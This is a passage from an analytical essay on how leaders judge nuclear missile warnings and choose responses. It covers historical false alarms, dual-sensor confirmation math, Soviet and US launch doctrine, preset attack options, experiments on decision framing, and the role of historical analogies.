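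Calling Carter would not have launched anything, because Carter would have had to decide for himself and could have spoken to the officers who doubted the alarm. Brzezinski never had to act, so a memoir can record only what he believed he was about to do, and no one can know whether he would have remained so determined once Carter started asking questions.

### Yeltsin and the Norwegian rocket

On January 25, 1995, at 9:24 a.m. Moscow time, scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway, to study the upper atmosphere. According to Podvig, it flew toward the North Pole and was due to climb to about 1,500 kilometers, which brought it into view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola Peninsula. The radar detected it, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm.

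Norway had announced the launch and the sea areas where ships should take care. Podvig thinks the notice most likely did not reach the radar's operators, and perhaps not the early-warning command center either. The rocket was also much larger than any Norway had previously launched from the site. If the operators knew the earlier rockets, they would have correctly recognized from experience that this one was different, but they would have needed information such as the notice to know why. Norway changed its notification procedures afterward.

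The next day Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident to talk to his military leaders. The briefcase, called Cheget, is the terminal for issuing the preliminary command, which is not yet a launch order. If Yeltsin was telling the truth, this is the only publicly known case of a leader opening a nuclear briefcase because of a warning.

Podvig doubts that it happened. No knowledgeable source without an interest in the matter has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals that day. He bases this on an oral history workshop about the incident, which the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas reported on in 2015. A message that Bruce Blair sent Podvig in 2014 is also some evidence that someone demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch, which could explain why Yeltsin spoke of having used it.

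A lack of confirmation is weaker evidence in a system as secretive as Russia's, and Blair wrote his message almost nineteen years after the event. But Podvig does not rely only on the lack of confirmation, and Yeltsin had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since the story showed him in command of the nuclear forces. More likely than not, he did not use the briefcase during the alarm.

Even if Yeltsin did, he would have been in a better position than Brzezinski. The General Staff would have validated the alarm before calling him, and his defense minister and the chief of the General Staff would have been on the line. He would have relied on their assessment, not on any experience of his own with warnings. At that stage they could have issued only the preliminary command, and no account suggests that they did.

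The political climate may have helped as well. Podvig believes Soviet and Russian officers found false alarms easier to dismiss because they expected nuclear war to follow a long crisis. Russia was in no such crisis with NATO in January 1995. A president could have reasoned the same way without any skill at reading warnings. No reliable record shows whether Yeltsin did, or whether he even heard about the rocket while it was in the air.

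Yeltsin made his claim only a day after the launch, so fading memory cannot explain the problems with it. The first news reports, on the day of the launch, were no more reliable. The Russian news agency Interfax cited a Defense Ministry source who said that missile defenses had intercepted the rocket. Russia had no missile defenses in the region, and Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

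## Rules that require confirmation or delay

In Gates's story, Brzezinski would not telephone President Carter until a second call had confirmed the attack. He could take this sensible precaution without knowing what a real attack looks like. Governments have turned such precautions into rules, so that less depends on whether an officer or a president has a trained intuition for attacks. Some rules require evidence from a second kind of sensor. Others require leaders to wait, or let them prepare to retaliate without ordering retaliation.

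### Satellite and radar together

American crews check satellite warnings against radar, an arrangement that Hart and Goldwater called "dual phenomenology". Sunlight on a cloud can look like a missile's heat to a satellite, but it cannot produce a missile track on radar. The moon caused a false warning from the Greenland radar in 1960, but it would not look like rocket exhaust to a satellite. An officer who waits for both sensors therefore does not have to recognize either illusion. Hayes found the same check in the 2011 STRATCOM instruction, where it helps determine how serious a threat is.

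If the two sensors fail independently, they should hardly ever give a false alarm together. Suppose, for illustration, that each has twelve false alarms a year and that each alarm lasts five minutes. A radar alarm overlaps a satellite alarm only if it starts within five minutes before or after it. Each satellite alarm therefore has a window of ten minutes, and twelve of them add up to 120 of the 525,600 minutes in a year. With twelve radar alarms a year, the expected number of overlaps is:

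**12 × 120 / 525,600 = 1/365 a year, or one in 365 years**

Suppose that one fault in a hundred strikes both sensors. With twelve false alarms a year, one will then appear on both about every eight years. A third kind of sensor would not help if the shared faults struck it too, because all three would still agree on a false attack about every eight years. If the three failed independently, they would agree on one about once in two million years.

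The table combines these rates with the made-up chances of attack from the discussion of Petrov's alarm (0.1% in a calm year and 5% in a crisis month). It assumes a real attack would always appear on both sensors.

| Where the alarm appears | False alarms of this kind | Chance it is real, calm year | Chance it is real, crisis month |
|---|---|---|---|
| On one sensor | 12 a year | 0.008% | 4.8% |
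| On both, no shared faults | 1 in 365 years | 27% | 99.5% |
| On both, one fault in 100 shared | 1 in about 8 years | 0.8% | 83% |

In the crisis month, a leader who wrongly assumed that the sensors shared no faults would estimate the chance of a false alarm at about 1 in 220, when it would be about 1 in 6.

In a report on launch on warning, later published by the National Security Archive (2019), analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas called the chance of a false alarm from any one system "negligible". They called the chance of matching false alarms from two systems "infinitesimal", because the two measured entirely different phenomena. Even the first estimate understated the risk. A White House analyst had reported in 1969 that half the initial reports from one kind of long-range radar were false, and that a new satellite might produce one false alarm a year.

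### What the two sensors share

The sensors may measure different things, but their data can pass through the same computers and reach officers on the same displays. A fault in that shared equipment can make both sensors appear to have detected an attack. Test data in November 1979 and a failed chip in June 1980 caused false alarms in that equipment, and officers dismissed them by bypassing it and checking the sensors directly.

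In 1980, SAC could check the data from only some of the sensors for itself. According to Hart and Goldwater, the radars that would confirm an attack by land-based missiles sent their data only to NORAD. If the Soviets had launched missiles from silos, SAC could have checked the satellite data for itself but would have received the radar confirmation through NORAD's computers.

Before June 1980, NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other posts. Engineers then gave it a display of the outgoing messages. They also changed the routine messages that tested the lines, which had used the same format as a real attack warning. After these changes, an alert would go off at NORAD if the system sent out a missile count. These repairs aim to reduce the 1% in the example, which would do far more good than making either sensor slightly more reliable.

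People can be a shared cause too. An officer who has begun preparing to retaliate may find it harder to believe that the warning is false. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who decide whether the country is under attack separate from those who respond. They admitted that hardly anyone had formally studied the question and called their view an "intuitive conclusion" that needed more study. The separation is incomplete today. Hayes reports that STRATCOM, which runs the nuclear forces, can assess a missile attack if the responsible command is unable to. *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll*, which contains the answers Correll gave the Senate before taking over STRATCOM, lists both nuclear operations and missile threat assessment among the command's duties.

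Even perfectly independent sensors would agree that a real missile was in flight, whatever it carried. The Norwegian research rocket of 1995 and the Oreshnik missile that hit Dnipro both had a hot motor and a solid body for sensors to detect. Confirmation by two sensors can settle whether something is flying and roughly where it is going, but not whether it is a nuclear attack or how to respond.

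A strict rule would also cause some missed attacks. If two sensors each independently detected 95% of real attacks, both would detect only about 90%. An enemy could make this worse. Hart and Goldwater noted that submarine-launched missiles could destroy a large part of the ground sensors and command posts early in an attack. An officer might then have to judge whether a radar was silent because there were no missiles or because it had been destroyed.

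### The Soviet preliminary command

The Soviet Union relied more on delay. In the second half of the 1960s, rival missile designers fought over strategy in a dispute known as the "small civil war", and the government appointed a commission to settle it. According to Podvig, Soviet planners considered launch on warning but chose to absorb an attack before retaliating.

The preliminary command made that choice workable. It enabled a launch order without giving one, and the General Staff would then wait for explosions, so leaders could respond to an alarm without first deciding whether it was true. If the alarm was false, no explosions would follow and they could stop there. Giving the preliminary command required much less confidence than launching missiles, although it removed a physical safeguard.

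An enemy might try to exploit the delay by killing the leaders before they could give the order. The preliminary command therefore also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if it had confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. A system called Perimeter could send the order to the silos using command missiles. Soviet documents from the 1980s discuss making the last step automatic, but Podvig found that the idea lacked support and that the system never operated that way, so someone would still have had to assess the situation. The officers at the reserve post would have been judging the first nuclear missile attack in history with almost nobody left to consult, and it is unclear how much freedom they had.

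Waiting for nuclear explosions before responding removes most of the judgments that nobody has had practice making. Once a warhead has exploded on their territory, leaders no longer have to judge whether the signal was a missile, where it was going or whether it was nuclear. A Pentagon advisory panel came close to this view in 1970, warning that a president might need confirmed nuclear explosions to be certain that an attack was happening or that retaliation was justified. But leaders would still have to judge whether the attack was deliberate and decide how to respond.

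Soviet planners could accept the wait because they did not need most of their missiles to survive. One document Podvig cites assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began to shorten the delay by strengthening its forces so that a missile could launch even after warheads had hit neighboring silos. Leaders would still have waited for the first explosions, but not for the attack to end.

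During the Carter administration, the State Department's intelligence bureau reported that up to 70% of Soviet intercontinental missiles could be ready to launch in about three minutes, which made launch on warning feasible. That speed would also be useful to a country that planned to fire during an attack. Moscow never tried to explain its procedures to the United States, and Podvig doubts that Americans would have believed the explanation. The delay in those procedures may have protected Soviet leaders from a hasty decision, but it didn't give an American president any reason to feel less hurried.

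Blair, by contrast, argued that launch on warning became central to the Soviet posture as the warning systems improved, according to the National Security Archive. Because there are so few documents, it is easier to evaluate the rule itself than to judge whether Soviet leaders would have followed it.

### Launching under attack or riding it out

American officials argued for decades about whether to fire the silo-based missiles before an enemy could destroy them or ride out the attack, letting the warheads land and retaliating with whatever was left. During the Cold War the Joint Chiefs gave "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" the same definition, a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. SAC used "launch under attack" for a launch that waited for some confirmation of the attack, but not for massive destruction.

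In the early 1970s, before he became defense secretary, Harold Brown argued that a Soviet attack on U.S. Minuteman missiles would be "relatively risky and unattractive" if the United States could launch on unambiguous warning. Chambers and colleagues still use similar arguments to defend the ability to launch promptly. They say it complicates an enemy's planning and lets a president use weapons before an attack destroys them or cuts the president off from them.

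For this purpose, the threat to command posts matters more than the threat to silos. A country that loses its silos can still retaliate with submarines, but only if an order can reach them. An attack on the command system also leaves the least time to launch. In 1981 a Pentagon report found that such an attack could begin 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time.

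Launch crews could practice their part in launch on warning, and Blair recalled rehearsing it a hundred times as a Minuteman officer between 1972 and 1974. The president's part was more difficult. A 1978 Pentagon study pointed out that the president and every potential successor would have to know the warning systems thoroughly and be ready to decide in very little time. The study concluded that a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so."

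A launch-under-attack option nevertheless entered the war plan on October 1, 1979. Two days later, Odom listened to the frightening call about a missile off Oregon, and that fall he objected to the option. He thought the warning system was "just not good enough" to show that U.S. silo-based missiles were being attacked. Under the option, U.S. missiles would be aimed at empty Soviet silos and some conventional military targets, and the launch might provoke a major Soviet response. If the president then ordered a larger attack, explosions from the earlier warheads could destroy many of those arriving later. Odom wanted Brzezinski to ask Brown to withdraw the option, but his memo probably went no further than Brzezinski.

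In the false alarm of November 1979, officers could soon rule out an attack because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. This is weaker evidence against Odom's opinion of the warning system than it seemed, because it is harder to establish what a real attack is aimed at. To be sure that the silos were the targets, officers would have needed accurate tracks. PARCS, the radar meant to characterize an attack, would have picked up Soviet intercontinental missiles only near the end of their flight, leaving very little time to launch.

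President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 13 left open whether the United States would launch missiles on warning of an attack. It stated that the country did not intend "to rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but it also required that Soviet planners face "strong uncertainty" about the American response. Bombers had to be ready to take off on warning, since their crews could turn back. A National Security Council study from about 1960 had already distinguished bombers from missiles in this way and called it essential not to fire missiles, which cannot be recalled, on a false warning.

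The directive sensibly allowed quick action with bombers on uncertain evidence, but it gave no guidance on how sure a president should be before using missiles. The Archive reads it as apparently forbidding launch on warning with intercontinental missiles but allowing launch under attack. That distinction is hard to draw because the Joint Chiefs defined the two terms identically.

Deterrence through uncertainty needs only the ability to launch promptly, and a president could keep that ability while privately resolving never to use it on a warning alone. In 1975 analysts at RAND, a research organization that works for the military, favored having the ability for its deterrent value, but thought the silo missiles were not important enough to justify depending on a decision to launch on warning. The weakness of this compromise is that the president would have to keep the private resolution even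 when advisers report that the silos have minutes left. The William J. Perry Project's *nuclear miscalculation* describes this pressure as "use them or lose them".

How sure a leader should be that an attack is real before launching depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose starting a nuclear war by mistake would be 100 times as bad as losing the silo missiles in a war the enemy had already begun. A leader should then launch only if the odds that the attack is real are better than 100 to 1, or about 99%. In the crisis month of the earlier table, the chance that a double alarm is real would be 99.5% if the sensors shared no faults, which is above that threshold, but only 83% if they shared one in a hundred faults.

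A defender of prompt launch could answer that an attack might also destroy the president's ability to order any retaliation, so the ratio should be much lower. At 4 to 1, even the 83% alarm would justify launching. The dispute is largely about whether submarines and communications would survive. If they would, a president who rode out the attack would lose some missiles but avoid a decision nobody has experience making. The evidence favors waiting in that case, though the president would still have to choose a response after the explosions.

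### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Recent official statements emphasize survival without giving up speed. Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for nuclear deterrence, told a House subcommittee in April that the silo-based missiles were both the "most responsive leg" of the nuclear forces and "highly survivable" (*Statement of Dr. Robert Kadlec*, 2026). He did not explain why they are survivable. A president can wait more safely if the reason is that an enemy would have to hit hundreds of separate silos, but if the missiles survive by launching before the warheads arrive, their survival still depends on the warning.

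Kadlec also described submarines as the most survivable leg of the nuclear triad and listed replacements for the aircraft that serve as airborne command posts and relay orders to the forces. In August, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, called for "secure second-strike forces", which can retaliate after an attack (Department of War, *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, 2026). In answers to the Senate, Correll described the same purpose for Golden Dome, the planned US missile defense, which, according to an executive order, is meant to guarantee a second strike. If these programs work, they will make delay less risky. Chambers and colleagues recommended better survivability for much the same reason but rejected giving up prompt launch.

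Colby told senators in March that he planned no formal review of nuclear policy and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). The Pentagon has since begun a less formal strategy review. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that the review will recommend more options for limited nuclear war.

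The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) cites an NBC News report that Colby wants to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to attack an enemy's nuclear forces on a massive scale. Such an attack works best before the enemy has fired, so a plan that depended on it less would give a president one less reason to hurry. Colby reportedly does not necessarily want to drop the requirement, and the change would leave American silos as exposed as before.

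China may be moving the other way. Testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (April 2026) described a shift toward launch on warning, or an "early-warning counterstrike", and estimated that China had loaded missiles into more than 100 silos. If this American assessment of a secretive rival is right, Chinese leaders, who promise never to use nuclear weapons first, will also need to know that a warning is true before they act on it, because a counterstrike to a false warning would be a first strike.

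## Preset attack options and briefing scripts for presidents

A president can use confirmation rules to judge how far to trust a warning, but must still choose a response. American planners do much of the choosing in advance by writing attack plans, called preset options. In an alert, the president would pick from a short list of them.

### From the call to the order

The government keeps the options and the wording of the briefing secret, so most public descriptions come from former officers and officials. A military aide stays near the president with the "football", a briefcase that holds equipment for reaching the command posts and descriptions of the options. The president carries the "biscuit", a card of identifying codes.

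In Blair's timetable, STRATCOM's commander has about a minute to brief the president once the president is on the call, and he may recommend one of the options. The president can ask questions, consult the advisers or decide to do nothing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president doesn't need the agreement of Congress or the military's leaders to order a strike.

After choosing an option, the president must confirm their identity. An officer at the command center reads out a challenge code, and the president replies with the matching code from the card. This check would catch an impostor, but not a president who has misunderstood the option or believed a false alarm. The command center then sends the launch crews a coded order, which Blair put at about 150 characters, and the crews compare it with codes in their safes. The crews already have the targets for each option,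 which helps them launch within minutes.

### A menu in place of memory

Klein's fireground commanders relied on their own memory both to recognize a situation and to come up with an action. In a nuclear alert, the warning crew judges the situation and gives the president a confidence rating, and the possible actions come from a menu that planners may have written years earlier. The president still has to imagine how an action would turn out, with no experience to draw on.

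Fire commanders can judge a plan to send firefighters up a staircase by imagining it, because they know how stairs burn. To judge a missile launch the same way, a president would have to know whether the enemy's leaders would stop or fire everything they had left. The briefing can include estimates, such as how many people each option would kill. Planners know a good deal about what one warhead does from tests and from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they have never been able to check their estimates against a nuclear war in which both sides had nuclear weapons.

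A commander who imagines an action and finds a flaw can also change the plan. A president who dislikes part of a preset option can do little in a few minutes except pick another option, because planners need longer than that to assign new targets and work out the timing.

The menu also leads presidents to choose differently from the commanders Klein studied, who seldom compared options side by side. A list encourages comparison, which is a sensible method for someone without experience. But the president can compare only the listed options, and only on the features the briefer has time to mention.

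### How the list grew

The first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which President Eisenhower approved in 1960, gave a president very little to choose between. It included a preemptive attack, for use if intelligence showed that a Soviet attack was coming, and a retaliatory attack. Both were massive attacks on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Kennedy's officials divided the plan into several options, and in 1974 President Nixon ordered much smaller ones, so that a president could answer a limited attack with a limited strike. Carter asked for still more flexibility in a 1980 directive.

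An attack option can stay in the war plans after a president has rejected the idea behind it. Analysts told Kennedy that Soviet retaliation for an American preemptive strike could cause 30 million US casualties, more than he had heard before. He observed that preemption was "not possible for us". According to the National Security Archive, planners kept a preemptive option anyway, and it was still in the plans decades later.

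Options can also grow while planners work on them. When Harold Brown supported adding launch under attack to the war plan, he and others had in mind an attack using only land-based missiles. SAC later convinced him that the plan's objectives also required bombers and submarine missiles. A president who remembered the original idea, of firing the silo missiles before they were lost, would have ordered a much larger attack than that. Preset options are thought out calmly in advance, but partly around the planners' own objectives, and a president with a minute's briefing has little chance to notice where their thinking differs from his.

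### What leaders have rehearsed

A president could reduce that problem by studying the options beforehand. Carter is often described as unusually interested in the procedure, and a document from the time supports this. After visiting the Pentagon's command center, he sent Brown a list of questions, and in March 1978 Brzezinski summarized the answers for him. One answer concerned how the Pentagon could reach Carter when he traveled. The communications officer on the trip normally let the command center make a test call in the first 24 hours at each new place. Brzezinski concluded that the command and warning system was "not in the best shape", and Carter wrote "I Agree" beneath the paragraph.

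This is strong evidence that Carter cared whether the system worked and that officers tested his telephone link. It does not show that he ever practiced choosing an option, though three of the five answers remain secret.

In his 1990 memoir, Ronald Reagan wrote that missiles from Soviet submarines could destroy the White House within six to eight minutes, and he asked, "How could anyone apply reason at a time like that?" The memoir is good evidence of what he thought of the procedure, at least by 1990, but weaker evidence of how much he had rehearsed it. Thomas Reed, who worked on Reagan's National Security Council staff, recalled that in March 1982 the president watched an exercise in which Soviet warheads gradually covered a map of the United States. But William Rogers, a former secretary of state, played the role of president in the exercise.

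General Andrian Danilevich, who had served on the Soviet General Staff, is the only source for a story about Leonid Brezhnev at a 1972 exercise. He told American interviewers in the early 1990s that Brezhnev was supposed to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. According to Danilevich, Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked his defense minister several times whether it was really only an exercise. Danilevich said he was standing close by, but he was recalling the event twenty years later. If his account is accurate, Brezhnev learned what giving such an order feels like but not how to judge a warning, because everyone around him already knew that no attack was under way.

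### Volunteers who played the president

In 1961, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara assured Senator John Stennis that fifteen minutes' warning would be enough to assess the evidence, confer with the president, send an order, and launch all the bombers on alert and some of the missiles. He was answering a question about whether the system could work that fast, not how well a president would choose in that time.

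The political scientist Sharon Weiner and the physicist Moritz Kütt have tried to study the president's choice with a virtual-reality simulation called The Nuclear Biscuit. The participant puts on a headset, takes the oath as president, and then hears that nuclear missiles are on their way to the United States. The participant has 15 minutes to respond. Aides present three attack options, which would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from IFSH, Kütt's research institute in Hamburg. The simulation ends when an aide displays the launch codes, so participants never learn whether they chose well.

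Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis* (Weiner, 2024) describes the work as one experiment and two controlled observations. Weiner concluded that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as US policy assumes.

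Most participants launched, but the researchers have given different impressions of how many. Kütt told the Guardian that "only very few decided not to respond", in an article reposted in ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*. Riles, in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner, puts the share who launched at two-thirds, which would mean a third did not. Kütt was speaking of the participants up to that point, so later ones may have been more cautious, or the two figures may cover different groups. Transcripts of the sessions and of interviews afterward could settle how many launched. Weiner and Kütt (2025), in *Nuclear Biscuit*, deposited them in a data archive, with their release delayed until December 2025.

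Even two-thirds is high, because participants had heard that the information was uncertain and that the alarm might be false. It suggests that many people will act on an unconfirmed warning if a briefing gives them a deadline and three ways to attack. Weiner says participants fell back on institutional habits and tried to protect military assets rather than put human survival first. But someone who believed the warning could have had a reason to save the missiles, so launching does not by itself prove that a person had stopped thinking.

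No president has more experience of this decision than a Princeton student has, so the study shouldn't be dismissed because its participants were not presidents. A better objection is that nobody would die if a participant launched, and some may have been curious to see what would happen. Global Zero, which campaigns for the elimination of nuclear weapons, also helped pay for the simulation and design it. That is a reason to want the full data, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

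### Officials who held back

Senior officials in Cold War wargames behaved quite differently. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined declassified records of games that included possible nuclear war and found that the players decided against nuclear attacks. They wanted to avoid provoking nuclear retaliation, but also worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, noted that the historical record supports nearly the same answer to the question in Pauly's title.

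Pauly's officials knew more about war than most of Weiner and Kütt's participants did, and their restraint may reflect that. But their reasons for restraint apply best before the country has come under nuclear attack. A leader who is told that hundreds of warheads are in flight, and believes it, can no longer avoid provoking an attack by holding back, and would probably care less about reputation.

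How a game goes also depends on who plays it. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes games at RAND in the early 1950s, when mathematicians and social scientists there were both trying to work out what nuclear weapons would do to war and politics. It reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch and the social scientists held back. Neither group had any experience of nuclear war, so they probably relied on the habits of their own fields, much as a president would rely on the habits of politics.

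### What the list does to the choice

Survey experiments let researchers study the options more closely, because they can change one and leave everything else alone. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues, reports on 2,957 American adults who read about an imaginary ground war with Iran. The United States was expected to win, but the expected number of American deaths varied between groups of participants. Participants could continue the war or end it with a nuclear strike on a city.

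Some participants were first offered a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and others one that would kill 2 million. Later in the survey, everyone chose again, this time from both strikes and the ground war.

| Choice | First offered the smaller strike | First offered the larger strike |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike, with only one available | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Smaller strike, with both available | 28.2% | 34.9% |
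| Larger strike, with both available | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Either strike, with both available | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Adding the larger strike to the list hardly changed the total, but adding the smaller one raised it by about 12 percentage points. One respondent who switched called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain".

Part of this increase involves no mistake, because a person can consistently accept a strike that kills 100,000 people and reject one that kills 2 million. The first column shows roughly how many people hold this view, since about 32% of that group supported a strike. The second group ended up with the same three choices, yet 40% of them supported one. With more than a thousand people in each group, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly two-thirds of the rise therefore seems to come from having seen the larger strike first, which should not affect anyone with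 a settled view.

An earlier account in Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* called this the decoy effect, in which a clearly worse option makes another look better. The published paper rejects that label for the main result, because the option that raised support was the less destructive one. Karlsson-Larsson, Slovic and colleagues (2025), in *To 'use or not to use' nuclear weapons?*, had already linked people's reasoning to a "better bomb effect", the difference in how the two bombs made them feel. (Slovic worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.)

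Support also depended on how the article described the lives a strike would save. Support for the smaller strike was 13.8% when the article gave no figure for American losses and 50% when it predicted 40,000 deaths. People were also less willing to save 8,000 troops by cutting expected deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than by cutting them from 8,000 to zero. A briefer describing the same attack could therefore affect the president's answer, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing which losses to mention.

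The participants were choosing whether to start a nuclear war and were given the facts as certain, so the experiment did not test whether they would believe a warning. Presidents might also have firmer views than members of the public, but firm views usually come from long thought about a subject or frequent experience with it, and presidents have rarely had either with these options.

In another survey experiment, Weiner found that more people declined to launch when the list included that option than when it contained only attacks with different death tolls. Some who would have picked the least deadly attack chose not to launch instead. Weiner infers that people in a crisis lack the presence of mind to ask for an option they haven't been offered.

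That inference may go too far. Survey respondents usually assume they have to pick one of the listed answers, while a president can interrupt the briefing and say no. Scientific American gives no percentages, and *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, lists the study as a manuscript. The virtual-reality results offer some support for the inference, since participants could decline and most did not.

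### Calm thinking, stored for later

The best argument for scripting an attack in advance is that the alternatives look worse. Planners can spend months on a plan, have lawyers review it, and work out how to keep American warheads from destroying one another. A president who improvised an attack in seven minutes could do none of this. Slovic and Lin argue that the fast, intuitive reactions people rely on in daily life may be the worst way to make nuclear decisions. If so, it makes sense to do as much of the thinking as possible before an alarm.

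A script may also restrain a leader who trusts his instincts too much. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* argues that rulers with few checks on their power tend to trust their gut because confidence helped them win that power. They also choose loyal advisers, who seldom tell them they are wrong. A leader learns nothing about missile warnings by winning a power struggle, but a fixed briefing at least gives him some information he did not ask for.

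The planners who wrote the preset attack options thought mainly about what to attack and with which weapons. They could not consider whether a particular warning would be true, because it did not exist yet. A list of attacks is useful only after someone has decided whether the warning is true, and having the list can make that question seem settled. Emergency checklists in other professions are also written calmly in advance, but people have corrected those after real emergencies.

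In the film *A House of Dynamite*, an aide hands the president a small card of options. Slovic and his co-authors object that the card assumes retaliation and barely presents restraint as an option. The real briefing may be better, but outsiders cannot tell. Planners may see no need to list doing nothing, because presidents are always free to choose it. The experiments suggest that listing it could still affect the president's decision.

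### The British letters

British prime ministers give instructions before any alert for what their nuclear submarines should do if an attack destroys the government. On taking office, a new prime minister writes a letter by hand to the commander of each of the four submarines that carry Britain's nuclear missiles. The commander opens it only after establishing that such an attack has happened. The choices reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, leaving the decision to the commander, and joining an ally's forces. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so the public has never learned what any prime minister ordered.

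A letter is also a script, but the leader responsible for the decision writes it, with time to think, and not retaliating is one of the ordinary choices. No one has to judge whether a warning is real, because the attack has already happened. Britain can work this way because all its nuclear missiles are on submarines. But the prime minister has to decide without knowing who will attack or why. The letters also apply only if the government is gone, so a prime minister who was still alive would have to decide at the time, as a president would.

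If a US president dies, the decision to launch passes to someone else. In the simulation, aides advised the Guardian's reporter to delegate launch authority to the vice president in case he did not survive. The vice president would then choose from the same preset options, with even less time and probably less preparation.

Britain also hoped for a say in the American decision, and in 1958 Prime Minister Harold Macmillan proposed that the two governments agree on a procedure for deciding to retaliate. Robert Fearey, a State Department official, thought there "might be time" to consult if sensors detected an attack on its way, but not once bombs were falling. The agreement that followed left such decisions to be made "in the light of the circumstances at the time", according to the National Security Archive, so the British were not guaranteed a place on the call.

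### Changing the menu

Weiner proposed in 2025 that every briefing include an option not to launch, "presented with equal visual and audio support". Slovic and colleagues want "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes, in the same format, along with non-nuclear responses and ways to signal that the United States wants to avoid escalation. They also suggest checklists, advisers who independently challenge the plan, and training in how to weigh enormous consequences. (They believe that only abolishing nuclear weapons would remove the danger.)

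"Pause and verify" is the more useful addition for a false alarm. It gives a president an order to give other than an attack, much as the preliminary command did for Soviet leaders. But the briefing would need to describe it in as much detail as the strikes, such as which forces would survive if the president waited twenty minutes and whether an order could still reach them. Otherwise a president would have to weigh exact figures for an attack against a vague assurance that waiting is safe.

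Leaders would also have to practice with the new page. The European Leadership Network (2026) has tested a prototype simulation of nuclear crisis decisions, which includes uncertain reports and machine-assisted advice, on a group that included military advisers. Former officials who tried The Nuclear Biscuit came away shaken. Richard Burt, who negotiated arms reductions for the first President Bush, said people "come out a changed person". Such rehearsals might persuade a president to study the options in advance, but they would be no better than any other exercise at teaching which warnings are real.

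Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to forbid a first nuclear strike unless Congress has declared war. The bill would do little about false alarms, because a president who believed one would think that the enemy had struck first.

In the Iran experiment, adding a smaller nuclear strike to the options led more people to choose a nuclear weapon, which is an argument against the extra limited options that the Pentagon's strategy review will reportedly recommend. But the smaller option also drew people away from the larger strike, whose support fell from 27.6% to 5.1%. If each participant's choice had been carried out, the average number of civilians killed by the bomb would have fallen from about 552,000 to about 137,000.

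That calculation leaves out the other side's response. Unlike Iran in the scenario, Russia or China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a small strike that started a large exchange would save no lives. Whether limited options are safer therefore depends on whether a nuclear war between two nuclear powers would stay limited, and planners have no experience of that either.

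## Historical analogies as borrowed experience

A president who has never been through a nuclear crisis can still consider what happened to people who faced something similar. When John F. Kennedy learned on October 16, 1962, that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, no leader had faced quite that problem before. He and his advisers drew analogies to Munich, Pearl Harbor, Korea and the outbreak of the First World War. Later presidents have used his handling of the crisis as an analogy for their own decisions.

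### What leaders use an analogy for

The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined this kind of reasoning in *Analogies at War* (1992), a book about America's 1965 decisions to fight in Vietnam. He defined an analogy as an inference that if two events agree in one respect, they may also agree in another. According to *Pearl Harbor In Reverse* (Tierney, 2007), Khong thought leaders use analogies for six tasks: to define the problem, understand what is at stake, think of possible responses, estimate the odds of success, judge whether a response is right, and see its dangers.

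Klein's fireground commanders get much the same things from recognition as a leader gets from an analogy. But the commanders draw on many fires, while the leader may draw on a single event that he read about in a book or in the newspapers of his youth.

Some scholars think leaders mostly use analogies to justify decisions they have already made on other grounds. Tierney suggests checking whether a leader used an analogy consistently in private and in public. This is possible for the missile crisis because Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings.

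Khong also drew on psychology to explain why leaders so often pick poor analogies. People tend to recall a case because it superficially resembles the present one, then cling to it and ignore evidence that doesn't fit. In a 1981 experiment, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked students how the United States should respond to an imaginary threat against a small democracy. Some read a version with irrelevant reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version with equally irrelevant reminders of Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall. The first group recommended a more forceful response.

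The experiment is evidence that superficial reminders can distort choices. It did not test whether a well-chosen analogy improves them, and nobody seems to have tested either effect on leaders in a nuclear crisis.

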